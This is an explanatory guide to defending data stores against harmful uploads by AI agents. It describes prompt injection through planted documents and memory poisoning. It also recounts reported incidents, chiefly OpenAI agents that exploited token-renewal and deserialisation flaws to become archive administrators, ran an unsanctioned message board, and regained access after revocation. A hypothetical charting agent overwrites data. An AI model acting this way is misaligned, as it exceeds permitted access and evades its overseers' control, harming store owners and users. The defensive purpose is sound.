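# Protecting a data store from harmful or unwanted code uploaded by AI systems

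## What a data store is, and how an upload can do harm

A data store is any shared place that keeps what someone writes to it and serves it to others. One example is the database where an online shop keeps its customers' orders. A package registry such as PyPI stores ready-made libraries for Python programmers to install. A dataset hub such as Hugging Face stores datasets, such as labelled bird photographs that a researcher might publish for other people to train models on. A code repository stores a program's source code and its history of changes. An AI assistant's memory is also a data store. It is often just a text file where the assistant notes, for example, that its user prefers metric units, and the assistant reads it again at the start of the next session.

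AI agents now do some of the writing to all of these stores. An AI agent is a language model connected to tools that let it run commands, call services and write files. *A Systematic Survey of Security Threats and Defenses in LLM-Based AI Agents* (Chu, 2026) defines an agent more fully, as one that also keeps state over many turns and carries out plans made of several actions. Such a plan may well include fetching something from a store and putting something back, which makes the agent both a reader (whoever fetches, runs or follows what the store holds) and a writer (whoever puts it there).

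An upload is anything a writer puts into the store. This includes file names, folder names, configuration and other metadata as well as files, because a program will process the metadata too and an agent may read it.

### From writing to use

A writer sends an upload to the store. A program called a parser turns the upload's raw bytes into structured data, such as the rows and columns of a table. The store keeps the result, and any reader can request it and use it.

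In practice, many stores open an upload on their own machines before any outsider has asked for it. Hugging Face's *Data Studio*, the documentation for the hub's built-in dataset viewer, describes how the hub automatically converts the first 5GB of every dataset to Parquet, a storage format suited to fast queries. The hub's converter is therefore the first program to read most datasets, and it runs inside the hub's infrastructure.

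An upload can also be used long after it is written. Chu points out that an attacker can plant something weeks before it takes effect, and sorts attacks by whether they work within one call to the model, within one session, across sessions, or from inside training data and model weights. So a month without problems after an upload is weak evidence that the upload is harmless.

### How stored bytes take effect

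Stored bytes do nothing until something acts on them. Hostile code that nobody runs is just text on a disk.

The most familiar danger is that a machine will run code contained in an uploaded file. Package formats commonly let an author attach code that runs when someone installs the package or first loads it, and *Setup Complete, Now You Are Compromised* (2026) counts these hooks among an attacker's basic means. Deserialisation, which means rebuilding program objects from a stored file, can also run code, because some formats store instructions for rebuilding the object and the program carries them out. A template is text with gaps for a program to fill in, and some template systems evaluate any expression placed in a gap, so writing a template is in effect writing a small program. The July 2026 intrusion into Hugging Face began with a dataset loader and a configuration template that ran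 code on a processing machine, according to the company's *Security incident disclosure* (2026).

An AI agent can also follow stored text as instructions. A language model receives both its instructions and its working material as text, and cannot reliably tell them apart. Prompt injection is text placed in what a model reads that makes it follow someone other than its user or operator. The text need not look like a command. Ahad, Hossain and colleagues (2026) built a pipeline of three agents that wrote financial reports, and uploaded a document styled as a compliance policy to its shared knowledge store. The document called for customer identifiers in reports where the real rules forbade them. In 59 of 65 valid tests with documents of this kind, the agents cited the planted text as their authority and complied. Nothing in the store was executable, so a scanner for hostile code would have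 found nothing.

The two routes can be combined. *Setup Complete, Now You Are Compromised* models an attack in which the attacker edits only a project's documentation, so that a coding agent installs a package from the wrong source, under the wrong name or in a vulnerable version. The repository contains no malicious code. The agent follows the text and fetches the package from outside the repository, and a machine then runs it.

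Finally, someone can train a model on the upload. The upload then shapes the model's weights, and any harm appears later, in a different system, perhaps only when its input contains a particular trigger. Chu's survey treats training data as a hiding place of this kind. Agents' own records can also become training data. Hugging Face invites users to push raw traces of sessions with coding agents into datasets, and anyone who trains on those traces trains on whatever the agents wrote. Harm by this route is also the hardest to reverse, because deleting the file from the store doesn't change a model already trained on it.

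Chu presents a theorem that a control at one layer of an agent system cannot detect an attack confined to another. The result depends heavily on how cleanly one can separate the layers, and the documentation attack above crosses them. Even so, a store that checks only for runnable code leaves two of the three routes open.

### Why an agent uploads something harmful

A person may direct an AI system to upload harmful code. *Who Owns This Agent?* (Chocron, Gressel and colleagues, 2026) calls this intentional harm, where the damage is the purpose of the deployment. It cites a suspected Chinese state-sponsored group that used Claude Code, Anthropic's coding agent, in an espionage campaign against roughly thirty targets. The equivalent at a package registry would be an operator who tells an agent to publish hostile packages under names one letter away from popular ones.

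Even when the operator is honest, something the agent reads can mislead it. Unit 42, the research team of the security company Palo Alto Networks, demonstrated this with a web page whose content manipulated how an agent summarised its session. The user's own agent then used its legitimate access to store the injected instructions in its memory, where they persisted into later sessions and could make it leak the user's conversation history.

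Plain mistakes are a third possibility. Chocron and colleagues describe a misconfigured price-monitoring agent that overwhelms another company's service. For a data store, the typical case is more likely to be an agent that is asked to publish a project folder and also publishes the password file in it.

The remaining reason is that an agent may understand its task correctly but pursue it by a forbidden means. SecurityWeek's *Prompted by OpenAI Disclosure, Anthropic Finds Its Own Models Hacked 3 Organizations* reported a similar case, in which Claude deployed a malicious Python package while trying to solve a security challenge, and a security company then installed it. To separate such cases from mistakes, *When Benign Inputs Lead to Severe Harms* (2026) has an evaluator read the agent's reasoning and judge whether the harmful step was an intended goal or a blunder made while pursuing something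 benign. The distinction matters because a more capable model should blunder less, but greater capability alone gives no reason to expect it to stop choosing forbidden steps.

Other papers classify these risks differently. Vyskočil, Pöschel and Knüpfer (2026), in *Concepts for Securing Agentic AI Coding and the Terok Environment*, list hallucination separately from other mistakes and add the risk that an agent acts on evil intentions nobody gave it. *When Actions Go Off-Task* (2026) groups all harm that arises from the agent's own limitations in one category and has another for actions that are only irrelevant to the task. The second category matters here because a data store can fill up with files that are unwanted but not dangerous.

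### Which checks depend on the reason

A store's owner usually cannot find out which of the four reasons applies. To read the agent's reasoning, the owner would need its transcript, which is held by the operator or the company that hosts the model. According to Chocron and colleagues, the affected service sees source accounts and network traffic, which do not identify the model's vendor, the session, or the account behind the agent.

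Ahad and colleagues make the stronger claim that auditing the model cannot distinguish an agent with a poisoned memory from one that is itself misaligned. They applied an existing attribution method to 64 failures caused by planted documents, and it attributed all 64 to the model. The paper is a preprint that tested only documents made for the study. The result is also limited because the agents mostly named the planted document in their reasoning. An investigator who has kept the retrieved text and the reasoning therefore has a lead, but an outside store owner rarely has either.

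Most checks examine the upload itself, so they don't depend on who made it or why. An install script that deletes files does so even if its writer meant no harm. A data store can test an upload's format, scan it for hostile code, open it in isolation and withdraw it afterwards in the same way whether it came from a criminal or a confused AI assistant.

The reason starts to count when the owner deals with the writer:

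- **Suspending an account** stops a malicious operator until the next account. With a mistaken agent, a notice to its operator may be enough. With a misled agent, someone has to find and remove the text that misled it, or the next agent to read that text may do the same thing.
- **Detailed error messages** let a mistaken agent correct its file. They also tell an agent that is looking for a way round the rule exactly where the rule ends.
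- **Written rules for agents** help mainly against mistakes. Vyskočil and colleagues report, from experience and not from a measurement, that agents sometimes obey such instructions and sometimes do not.
- **Tracing an agent to its operator** can be simple when the operator is honest. Chocron and colleagues place a distinctive string in content the agent will read, and the vendor then searches its logs for that string. A dishonest operator can rewrite incoming text to strip the string out, which calls for subtler markers.

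### What an AI writer changes

People have long uploaded hostile files. Those written by AI differ mostly in degree, but the difference is large.

One obvious problem is volume. A single operator can run many agents at once, and the log of the Hugging Face intrusion contains more than 17,000 events. Well-meant uploads strain reviewers too. Vyskočil and colleagues cite a study by Siddiq and colleagues of over 33,000 pull requests (proposed changes to a code repository) written by agents. The study found that proper review takes a growing amount of human effort. If a person must check every upload, either uploads will pile up waiting for review or the checks will become cursory.

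Agents are also persistent. When a step fails, a coding agent reads the error message, changes something and tries again, and it tends to continue until it has finished the task. This persistence makes it useful, but also affects how a store should write its rules. A deny-list admits everything except what it names, while an allow-list admits only what it names. Vyskočil and colleagues consider both insecure as limits on an agent's commands, and mention reports of agents that got around a ban on one program by using the same functions through a script. They add that this is true whether the agent's intent is good or bad. Their objection carries less weight against an allow-list of file formats, because a permitted command can often be made to do nearly anything, whereas a plain table of numbers can be misused in far fewer ways.

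AI systems can also be skilled at finding flaws, and many instances can share what they find. Wijk, Cotra and Greenblatt (2026), in *Brief independent investigation of agents’ behavior, reasoning and collaboration*, found that roughly 1,200 OpenAI agents, meant to be isolated from one another, had exchanged over 70,000 messages and files on an unsanctioned message board that grew out of an internal package repository. After one agent found a flaw in how Hugging Face handled datasets and another posted a reproduction of it, hundreds of agents switched to exploiting it. The episode is weak evidence of how often ordinary agents behave like this, because the conditions were unusual. OpenAI had launched tens of thousands of agents on hacking tasks, some of which were unintentionally impossible. But it shows that a limit on attempts per account can miss the scale of an attack, because what one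 instance learns from a rejection may reach all the others.

### Injected protocols

The message board is an example of stored text that coordinates its readers. Security writing has no settled name for this, but it can be called an "injected protocol": a set of instructions or a messaging convention that one system writes into a store and other systems then follow without the owner's approval.

Papadopoulos, Shah and colleagues (2026) give a harmless example in *Mind Viruses*. They set up a team of six coding agents and gave one of them a prompt, refined over many rounds of selection, to spread concern for whales. That agent could only send messages. The other agents took up the theme and started a "cetacean acoustic preservation project" that the system's owners had not asked for. They recorded it in their memory files, which survive when an agent's working context is wiped. An agent that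 later starts from such a file can take up the project as though it were its own work.

This is an injected protocol because nobody approved it. The wording could be identical in a project that somebody had ordered. Teams of agents need conventions, and a shared note that assigns tasks is normal when the owner wants it there. A filter that checks only the text therefore cannot distinguish an injected protocol from an approved one.

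Papadopoulos and colleagues call the risk real but currently limited. In their tests, harmful ideas spread less readily than benign ones, and a brief warning in an agent's standing instructions made the agent almost completely immune.

### One dataset and its readers

Suppose an agent uploads a small dataset of bird counts to a hub. The dataset contains a data file with the counts and some free-text observations, a configuration that assigns files to training or testing, and a description for visitors.

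| Part | Who or what acts on it | What can go wrong |
|---|---|---|
| Data file | The hub's converter, then the programs of people who download it, then perhaps a training run | A malformed file exploits a flaw in the converter; false counts distort a model; an observation contains text that an agent takes as an order |
| Configuration | The hub's viewer and the program that loads the dataset | An entry names the wrong file; a template inside it runs code |
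| Description | A web browser, human visitors, and agents looking for directions | A set-up instruction sends an agent to a hostile package |

The table lists the configuration and the description separately, but Hugging Face's *Dataset Cards* explains that one README file can hold both, with the settings in a header at the top and the description below. Programs act on the header, while people and agents read the rest, so a check that treats the README as harmless text would miss what the header can make a program do.

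Some failures in the table can happen without an attacker. If the agent lists the test file under training by mistake, every program still works as designed, but the model's test score is worthless because the model was trained on the answers.

Some datasets used to have a fourth part, a loading script that readers had to run to get the data. In the forum thread *Dataset repo requires arbitrary Python code execution*, a maintainer said that the hub had switched off its viewer for datasets with scripts because some people were abusing it, and recommended plain data formats instead of scripts. It is often simpler to stop readers from running code than to judge which code is safe.

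### The order of the checks

Before anything is uploaded, the owner decides which agents may write to the data store, and to which parts. When an upload arrives, validation tests it against a stated rule and rejects it if it does not comply. Sanitisation instead changes the upload, removing its dangerous parts or making them inert. Until these checks have finished, the upload should be kept in quarantine, where the checks can access it but ordinary readers cannot.

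Scanners and human reviewers then look for hostile code. If they cannot tell whether an upload is safe by inspecting it, the store opens or runs it in a sandbox, an isolated environment with little access to anything else. Text that agents may read needs separate treatment, because it can pass all of these tests and still work as an instruction.

The owner of a data store needs to be able to undo the release of an upload. A digest, a short fingerprint computed from a file's content, changes if the content changes, so a reader can confirm that the file it received is the one the store checked. Provenance, a verifiable record of who or what produced the upload, from which source and by which process, lets the owner find related uploads when one turns out to be bad. The owner also has to measure how well the checks work, using the number of harmful uploads that get through and the false positive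 rate, which is the share of harmless uploads wrongly flagged. Agents produce so many uploads that even a low false positive rate can overwhelm the reviewers. For example, a rate of one per cent across 100,000 harmless uploads produces a thousand false alarms.

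## Deciding who may write, and what

Checking uploads takes time and produces false alarms, so the owner of a data store should first decide which agents need to upload anything. The owner should also decide where those agents may write, in which formats and how much. This follows the principle of least privilege, under which a person or program gets only the access its task requires.

The store itself has to enforce these decisions, because agents don't reliably obey written rules. The US National Institute of Standards and Technology (NIST) takes the same view in *Design Tenets for Agent Identity Management Systems* (Booth, 2026), which sets out ten principles. According to Biometric Update's *NIST sets 10 principles for AI agent identity and authorization*, these separate what an agent may do from what it decides to try, and state that "guardrails alone are insufficient".

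### One identity per agent

A program usually gains access to a store by presenting a credential, such as a password or a token (a string of characters that the store issues). The store looks up what that credential allows. If ten agents present the same credential, the store can't treat them differently, and its log shows a single writer.

OpenAI's *Hugging Face Incident Technical Report* (2026) describes this problem in the internal package archive that the company's agents later turned into a message board. OpenAI trained and tested models in isolated containers, some of which needed software packages. To keep the containers away from public registries, it ran its own archive on a product called Artifactory. Many workloads shared one credential by design. It was meant only for fetching packages, but it also let them write to the archive.

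According to the report's timeline, an agent first wrote a file on 20 April 2026. On 12 May an agent left a note asking for a file it could not find, and others soon began leaving notes too. The shared credential they had been given let them do this without breaking in. On 26 June agents used that credential to exploit a flaw in the way the archive renewed tokens, and obtained administrator rights.

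Late on 4 July, heavy agent traffic made the archive unavailable. Responders investigated the outage the next day, found the compromise, took the archive offline and revoked the agents' credentials. Over 5 and 6 July, OpenAI removed the shared credential from new workloads and restricted the kinds of request agents could make to the archive. Testing resumed on 7 July. On 8 July, agents were writing to the rebuilt archive again, this time by creating folders with messages in their names.

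Removing the credential blocked only one way of writing to the archive. The report doesn't identify the permission that allowed the folders to be written, but it records that on 9 July the archive issued year-long tokens to anonymous callers. After revoking a credential, an owner should therefore try to write from an agent's environment, both with the old credential and with none.

A permission's name is a poor guide to what it allows. OpenAI's timeline lists the removed credentials as "shared reader credentials", although agents had been writing with them for weeks. A permission can also allow less than it appears to. In *Scanning the Harness*, Kapner, Soceanu and colleagues (2026) searched public configurations of coding agents for permissions that were too broad. Their scanner treated permission to use a file-search program as permission to run anything, because that program can launch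 others. The agent's documentation showed that the permission didn't extend that far, and the researchers withdrew 62 findings. A second script, written to audit the scanner, had made the same error.

Shared credentials also make it harder to tell which workload uploaded a file. If 500 workloads use one account and one of them uploads a hostile file, the archive's log records the time and an account name that all 500 share. Investigators then have to match the time against network records or the agents' transcripts, if anyone kept them. On 27 June, after an alert from a separate monitoring tool, OpenAI's responders traced suspicious network scanning to a particular evaluation, but an evaluation can contain hundreds of tasks, each with its own agent. Responders may also hesitate to revoke a shared credential, because doing so stops every workload that depends on it.

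Lending an agent a person's credentials causes similar confusion, because the store records the agent's actions as the person's. In July 2026, OpenAI's agents found 14 Hugging Face users' tokens, all with write access, in a public dataset. Anything an agent uploaded with one of these tokens would have looked like an ordinary user's work.

*Accelerating the Adoption of Software and AI Agent Identity and Authorization* (Booth, Fisher and colleagues, 2026), a NIST draft for public comment, proposes that access systems distinguish agents from people and link each agent to the user it acts for. It leaves open whether an agent's identity should be permanent or last for one task. A data store can combine the two by giving each agent a lasting identity and each run a new number, so that the owner can block a single run or the whole agent. Issuing, renewing and withdrawing these identities adds administrative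 work, but tools such as SPIFFE, a framework that gives running programs cryptographic identities, can automate much of it.

This helps a company more than a public registry, because the draft covers agents inside an organisation and leaves out external agents from untrusted sources, which a public registry has to deal with.

### Read-only by default

Most agents that use a package registry only need to install packages. If they start with read-only access, they can't upload anything by the ordinary route, whether by mistake or on purpose. The drawback is that an agent that later needs write access has to wait for someone to grant it.

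Owners often grant more access than needed because the available tool or account includes it. OWASP, a non-profit foundation known for its lists of common software risks, describes this problem under "excessive agency" in its *Top 10 for LLM Applications* (2025). In one of its examples, a tool that only needs to read from a database connects with an account that can also change and delete records. Creating a second, read-only account for the tool fixes this and takes a few minutes.

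An agent with read-only access can still reach the store's software, which may have flaws. The agents that became administrators of OpenAI's archive used a renewal service that any holder of the shared credential could reach. An agent that only installs packages doesn't need such a service, so the owner should block that agent's access to it.

When an agent does need to write, its permission can list the file formats it may upload. An agent that produces tables has no reason to upload scripts, so blocking them won't interfere with its work unless its task changes.

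### Private areas and append-only storage

An agent that needs to save files doesn't necessarily need to save them where others will read them. Vyskočil and colleagues give every task its own copy of the main code repository. The agent can change, branch and merge freely in that copy, but never has direct access to the original. A person reviews the result and decides which changes to pass on. The reviewer can ignore the intermediate steps but still has to judge the finished code, which Vyskočil and colleagues admit is "certainly not trivial", especially if the agent is hiding something. The copies also go out of date as the main repository changes.

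A private area has to be closed to other agents, and its owner should empty it when the task ends. On 19 July, agents in a new test run at OpenAI found key material that earlier agents had left in a part of the archive anyone could read. They used it to make themselves administrators again.

Files already in common areas need protection. In append-only storage, a writer can add files but can't change or delete existing ones. If a faulty agent publishes a bad version of a dataset, the good version survives and the owner can return to it. Readers who always fetch the latest version will still get the bad one.

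The drawback is that mistakes also stay in the store. If an agent publishes a password file, it can't take the file back, so a person needs the right to delete. Storage also fills up with old versions. For large files that change every hour, the owner might keep only the last thirty versions, but an attacker could then push out the good ones by uploading thirty bad ones.

The ban on overwriting must also cover files that the store fetches itself. Starting on 9 July, an agent exploited a flaw in how OpenAI's archive kept copies of outside material. The archive fetched a container image (a packaged program with everything it needs to run) from a source the agent controlled and saved it under the name of a trusted image. OpenAI found no evidence that any workload ran it. A ban that applied only to uploads would not have covered this, because the archive itself saved the file.

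### Limits on size, rate and time

Sustained traffic from agents brought the archive down on 4 July, which is a good reason to set rate limits. Limiting the size of uploads helps keep the disk from filling up, and limiting their number also helps keep reviewers from receiving more than they can check.

The owner should limit the number of files and folders and the length of their names, as well as the total storage used. An empty folder takes up almost no space, so a quota in megabytes would hardly have limited the messages that agents wrote in folder names.

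Each operator needs a total upload limit in addition to the limit per agent. If each agent may upload 200 MB a day, an operator with a thousand agents can upload 200 GB a day without any of them breaking the rule. These limits can delay honest work, because it comes in bursts. A team that finishes a year's survey may need to upload it in one afternoon, and has to ask for a temporary increase.

Credentials can also have limits. Making a token expire after an hour instead of a year prevents a thief from using it for months. @IT's *ヒューマン・イン・ザ・ループ万能説崩壊 NISTが提唱するAIエージェント運用のあるべき姿*, a Japanese article on a NIST blog post of August 2026, reports the advice that short-lived agents should have equally short-lived credentials with narrow permissions. It also mentions DPoP, a technique that makes a stolen token harder to use by tying it to its rightful holder.

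NIST says in its post that it is already possible to issue tightly scoped tokens, restricted to a particular service. In September NIST (2026) finalised separate guidelines on protecting tokens from misuse. But if tokens are short-lived, a long upload may fail halfway when its token expires, and the service that renews tokens becomes a target. The flaw that gave OpenAI's agents administrator rights was in such a service, which accepted a forged token and returned a valid one.

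Another option is to keep the credential away from the agent. In the system built by Vyskočil and colleagues, a program outside the container intercepts the agent's requests and inserts the real credential before sending them on, so the agent never sees the credential and can't leak it. The agent can still misuse the connection while the task is running, so the credential's permissions must be narrow.

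### When to ask a person

Some owners will want a person to approve every write. Vyskočil and colleagues accept that this works if the person really checks each step. But they argue that it removes the benefit of having an agent, and that most developers end up choosing "allow all". @IT reports that NIST has similarly warned that people who face constant requests approve them by reflex.

Kapner and colleagues found that 165 of 2,660 public agent setups (6.2 per cent) contained broad advance approval for running commands or using tools. The figure covers what the setup files declare, not what any agent did with that approval. It also leaves out everyone who clicks "allow all" on their own machine without publishing the setting.

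Approval should be saved for rare events. An agent that adds forty tables a day to an existing dataset can do so without asking, while a person approves any new dataset name or first upload in a new format. A new name can imitate a popular package or create a place that nobody is monitoring. On 5 July OpenAI's responders found repositories in the archive that nobody had authorised, and a request for approval might have revealed the first of them sooner. By then, though, agents had administrator rights and could perhaps have switched off an approval rule enforced by the archive itself, so a separate system should enforce the rule.

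### Three agents and two stores

For example, a small team that studies birds might keep its counts in a dataset store and its software in an internal package registry, and run three agents. It could loosely restrict access by having all three agents share a credential that never expires, or more strictly by giving each agent its own credential that lasts an hour.

| Agent | Loose version, both stores | Strict version, dataset store | Strict version, package registry |
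|---|---|---|---|
| Survey agent: turns field notes into tables | Read, write, overwrite, delete | Read all; add new tables to an intake folder, up to 200 MB a day | Read |
| Charting agent: draws charts from the counts | Read, write, overwrite, delete | Read all; write to a private scratch folder of 1 GB, emptied weekly | Read |
| Coding agent: maintains the library that loads the data | Read, write, overwrite, delete | Read one sample dataset | Read all; propose new versions of that library for a person to approve |

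One day the charting agent's charts look wrong because of a bug in the loading library. The agent tries to repair the library, though nobody has asked it to.

Under the loose permissions, the charting agent replaces the library with its own version. The other two agents install the library whenever they start, so its code now runs on their machines too. The new version has its own bug, and the survey agent starts saving wrong counts. Meanwhile, the charting agent finds some old counts that don't fit its chart, treats them as errors and overwrites them, which destroys the originals. The log attributes everything to the shared account. When the team finally notices and revokes the shared credential, all three agents stop.

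Under the strict permissions, the registry rejects the new version and the dataset store rejects changes to the counts. The agent can still repair a copy of the library in its scratch folder and use it for its own charts, which may be all it needed. Its writes can do no more to either store than fill its gigabyte of scratch space. However, it can still give the team a misleading chart, and if it has a way to send data out, it can leak any count it is allowed to read.

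The strict version offers less protection against the other two. If the survey agent misreads the field notes, it will write false but plausible counts to the intake folder, where it has full permission to write. If the coding agent proposes a hostile version of the library, the only safeguard in the table is the person who has to approve it. The team therefore still has to check what agents write, even where they have permission.

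### What agents can do without shared write access

People who rely on agents may object that these limits make the agents useless, because their value lies in working unsupervised. Booth and colleagues ask how anyone can set least privilege for an agent whose actions are hard to predict.

But most of that unpredictable work doesn't require write access to a shared store. An agent needs only read access to answer questions about a dataset, compare two versions of a file, look for errors in someone's code or install packages. To clean a table, write and test a program or try ten ways of fitting a model, it needs somewhere to save files, but that can be a private scratch area where it can write freely. The agent needs shared write access when it has to publish the result or update something that others rely on, such as a common task list.

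The more serious difficulty is that an owner who refuses a persistent agent the access its task requires may be encouraging it to look for another way in. The notes in OpenAI's archive began with an agent that couldn't get a file it needed. In the hacking tests that followed, which were extreme, no model had ever solved 198 of the 898 tasks, yet 93 per cent of the tasks that agents discussed on the message board were among those 198. OpenAI also found that during training its models increasingly probed their surroundings, especially when the tools they expected were missing.

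The owner should compare the agent's permissions with its task before it starts. The agent also needs a simple way to report that it is blocked and ask for more access, and its operator should treat such a report as an acceptable result. Some tasks need broad access, such as converting every file in a store to a new format. In those cases, the owner can first make a backup that the agent can't reach, then grant the access for an afternoon and let it expire.

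## Checking the form of an upload on arrival

An agent with narrow permissions can still upload a damaged or dangerous file of a kind it is allowed to upload. The store therefore has to check each file on arrival, before other programs rely on it. It can reject a bad upload (validation) or change it until it complies (sanitisation). Both deal only with form, so they can establish that a column of bird counts contains whole numbers, but not that the counts came from real sightings.

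### From raw bytes to an accepted file

Suppose an agent uploads a compressed table of bird counts. The store can check it in this order:

1. Decode the upload. The store unpacks the compression and turns the bytes into characters, using one declared encoding. It stops if the unpacked data passes a size limit, because a small compressed file can expand until it fills a disk.
2. Bring the text to one standard form. The letter "é", for example, can be a single character or an "e" followed by a separate accent. The two look identical on screen, but a program that compares them will treat them as different unless the store first converts one into the other.
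3. Parse the whole upload. The parser builds the rows and columns, and the store rejects the file if anything is left over or out of place.
4. Compare the result with an allow-list. Each row must have a valid date, a species code from a fixed list and a whole number between 0 and, say, 100,000. The store also rejects columns that the rule doesn't mention.
5. Store or process the table. The store can write a fresh file from the parsed values and discard the original, so that nothing the parser skipped over survives.

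The same checks can fail if the store changes the order of the steps. Suppose the store blocks file names that lead out of the intake folder by searching each name for the symbol that means "parent folder". A writer can encode that symbol the way web addresses do. If the store searches before it decodes, it finds nothing, and the file lands outside the intake folder. The store should decode the name first, then work out the file's final location and check that it is inside the folder. It should also decode only once, because decoding again after the check can produce the forbidden symbol.

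The agents that attacked OpenAI's internal package archive exploited a mistake of this kind. OpenAI reports that on 13 July 2026 the agents got the archive to fetch a package written in the Ruby programming language. The archive's software rebuilt program objects from the package's nested dependencies before checking that this was safe. This let the agents run their own code on the archive and take the key it used to sign administrators' tokens.

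Fully checking an upload takes time, especially for a dataset of several hundred gigabytes, so operators of a store that serves previews within seconds have a reason to skip some checks. The store can check the file in pieces while holding the upload in quarantine. But it shouldn't release the first piece just because that piece is clean, since a later piece may change how a program reads it.

### Why rejecting is usually safer than repairing

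When a store finds something forbidden in an upload, deleting that part and keeping the rest often goes wrong.

Suppose a store deletes the banned word "cat" wherever it occurs. If a writer submits "cacatt", deleting the "cat" in the middle joins the remaining letters into another "cat". The store could fix this case by repeating the search until it finds nothing more, but the rule would still damage harmless text. It would change "concatenate" to "conenate", and the writer might never find out.

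Repairing numbers is riskier, because a wrong repair can still look valid. Much of Europe writes one and a half as "1,5". A store that strips commas turns a bird's weight of 1,5 kilograms into 15, and every later check will accept 15 as a number. If the store instead rejects the row, the agent that sent it can look up the expected format and send the row again. Agents are good at this sort of correction, so rejection creates less work than it would if a person had to fix every file by hand. The store can name only the field and the required format in its error message, which limits what a hostile agent learns about the rule.

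A repair also changes the file's digest, so a writer can no longer confirm that the store holds what it sent. The store then has to keep a record linking the two versions.

Some repairs are reasonable. Converting line endings changes nothing that matters in a table. A store can also turn an uploaded photograph into plain pixels and save them as a new image, which drops anything hidden in the original's metadata. This is closer to rebuilding the file than to deleting parts of it, because the store keeps only the data it has parsed. The program that reads the original must still safely handle a file that may be malicious, as Hugging Face's converter must when it turns datasets into Parquet.

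### Storing the surname O'Brien

Databases show how an ordinary value can turn into a command. Many databases accept commands in a language called SQL, in which single quotation marks show where a piece of text starts and ends. A program that adds an observer named Smith to the bird survey might send this command:

`INSERT INTO observers (surname) VALUES ('Smith')`

If the program builds the command by pasting the surname between the quotation marks, O'Brien causes trouble:

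`INSERT INTO observers (surname) VALUES ('O'Brien')`

The database takes the apostrophe as the end of the text, so it reads the surname as "O" and the letters "Brien" as part of the command. This causes an error, and O'Brien can't join the survey. Someone could instead enter text after the apostrophe that forms a valid command, perhaps one that deletes records. This is SQL injection, one of the oldest and best-known flaws in web software.

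The program could refuse all apostrophes, but it would also refuse names such as O'Brien. It could instead escape them, which means marking each apostrophe so that the database treats it as an ordinary character. In standard SQL, the program writes the apostrophe twice, as in `'O''Brien'`. Escaping works when the program does it correctly everywhere it builds a command, but the rules differ between databases, and a programmer who forgets one place leaves the database open to attack. Escaping quotation marks also doesn't protect a field such as an age, which has no quotation marks around it. If two parts of a program each escape the name, the database stores "O''Brien".

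A parameterised query avoids the problem by sending the command and the value separately:

`INSERT INTO observers (surname) VALUES (?)`

The question mark is a placeholder. The database first parses this command as an instruction to add one surname. The program then supplies "O'Brien" as the value. The apostrophe can't change the command, because the database has already parsed it. The program therefore doesn't need a list of dangerous characters, and the name is stored with its apostrophe.

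Placeholders can stand for values but generally not for the name of a table or column, so a program that lets a writer choose a column should check the choice against an allow-list. They also protect only the command that uses them, so the flaw returns if another program later pastes the stored surname into a command of its own. If an AI agent writes whole SQL commands itself, parameters can't prevent it from writing a harmful one. The store can instead offer the agent a few fixed operations, such as "add an observation", and use parameters inside them.

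### Formats that run code and formats that hold data

Some file formats mix data and commands by design. Python programmers often save objects with a built-in tool called pickle, which for years was the usual way to share machine-learning models. A pickle file is a list of instructions for rebuilding the saved object. Most of them put numbers and text in place, but one kind finds a function by name and another calls it. These two are used to recreate objects such as dates and tables, but a malicious file can use them to name a function that runs commands on the computer, and Python will call it while loading the file. Python's documentation therefore warns people to load pickles only from sources they trust.

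Safetensors, a format that Hugging Face developed for models, leaves out such instructions. The file starts with a header that lists each grid of numbers by name, number type, shape and position, and the rest of the file is the numbers. A program that loads the file copies the numbers into memory, and the format has no way to specify a function to call. The security company Trail of Bits reviewed the format's software in 2023 and found no flaw that let a file run arbitrary code. It did find that missing checks allowed a file to be valid both as safetensors and as another format. The developers then fixed this.

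Pickle nevertheless remains common. Kellas, Christou and colleagues (2025), in *PickleBall*, found that 44.9 per cent of popular models on Hugging Face still used it. One reason is that safetensors holds only grids of numbers, while some models are Python objects with more structure. Another is that many older files have never been converted.

A restricted loader is a compromise that reads pickle files but calls only the functions on an allow-list. PyTorch, a widely used machine-learning library, has used such a loader by default since version 2.6, released in January 2025. The allow-list is hard to choose. If it is short, harmless models fail to load. Kellas and colleagues report that about 15 per cent of the pickle models couldn't load under restrictive policies. Users whose model won't load may well switch the restriction off.

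PickleBall makes a separate list of permitted functions for each machine-learning library. It analyses the library's source code to find which functions its models need, then blocks all others when someone loads a file. In tests, it rejected all the malicious models, a strong result against known attacks, but loaded only 79.8 per cent of the harmless ones. According to the paper, an attacker might also combine permitted functions into something harmful. Restricted loaders can have bugs as well. In April 2025 PyTorch's developers disclosed that, in versions up to 2.5.1, a malicious file could run code even when the user had chosen the restricted loader.

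For a new data store, the simplest policy is to accept only data formats and reject pickle. But a store with years of pickle files can't do this without breaking other people's work. It can instead refuse new pickle files, label the old ones, check them with scanners made for pickle, and convert what it can. Converting a pickle file usually requires loading it, so the store should do this on an isolated machine.

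Storing one file in a safe format does not make the other files in an upload safe. A model's folder may contain a Python script alongside a safetensors file, and if the model needs that script in order to run, using the model takes as much trust in the script's author as loading a pickle does.

### Keeping the input simple enough to check

Safetensors is easier to check than pickle because it can express less. Sassaman, Patterson, Bratus and colleagues develop this idea in *Security Applications of Formal Language Theory* (2013), a founding paper of language-theoretic security (LangSec). They treat the set of all acceptable inputs as a language with a grammar. A program should check that the whole input belongs to the language before acting on any of it.

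The difficulty of checking an upload's form depends on the language it is written in. To check that a date has the form 2026-05-14, a program reads ten characters and needs almost no memory. A configuration file with brackets inside brackets takes more work, because the program has to keep track of which ones are still open, but standard methods always finish with a yes or a no. If the upload is a program in a general-purpose language, a checker can still confirm that it follows the language's grammar, but no checker can determine what every possible program will do when someone runs it. This follows from Alan Turing's 1936 proof that no general method can decide whether an arbitrary program will ever stop.

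Sassaman and colleagues recommend the least powerful language that meets the need. If a field needs a number, the format should accept only a number, even if a formula would occasionally be convenient.

Researchers in this field also object to scattering checks through a program, and they call a program written this way a "shotgun parser". Suppose the bird survey's software reads and saves one row at a time, then finds at row 900 that the file is malformed. By then it has saved 899 rows of a file it should have refused.

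A store's owner rarely gets to design the formats that users upload. Scientists already have their data in formats with hundreds of features, and a store that refuses these formats will lose those scientists. The owner can still accept a smaller version of a format, such as spreadsheets without macros (small programs inside the spreadsheet). Some users will lose a feature they rely on, but probably far fewer than would be affected by refusing the format altogether.

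Free text is harder to check. A grammar can restrict its length and characters, but a sentence written to mislead an AI agent can still meet those limits.

### When two parsers read one file differently

A store may check an upload with one program while its readers open it with another. If the two programs interpret the file differently, readers get content that the store did not check.

The bird dataset's configuration might contain this line in JSON, a common format for structured data:

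`{"file": "counts.csv", "file": "notes.csv"}`

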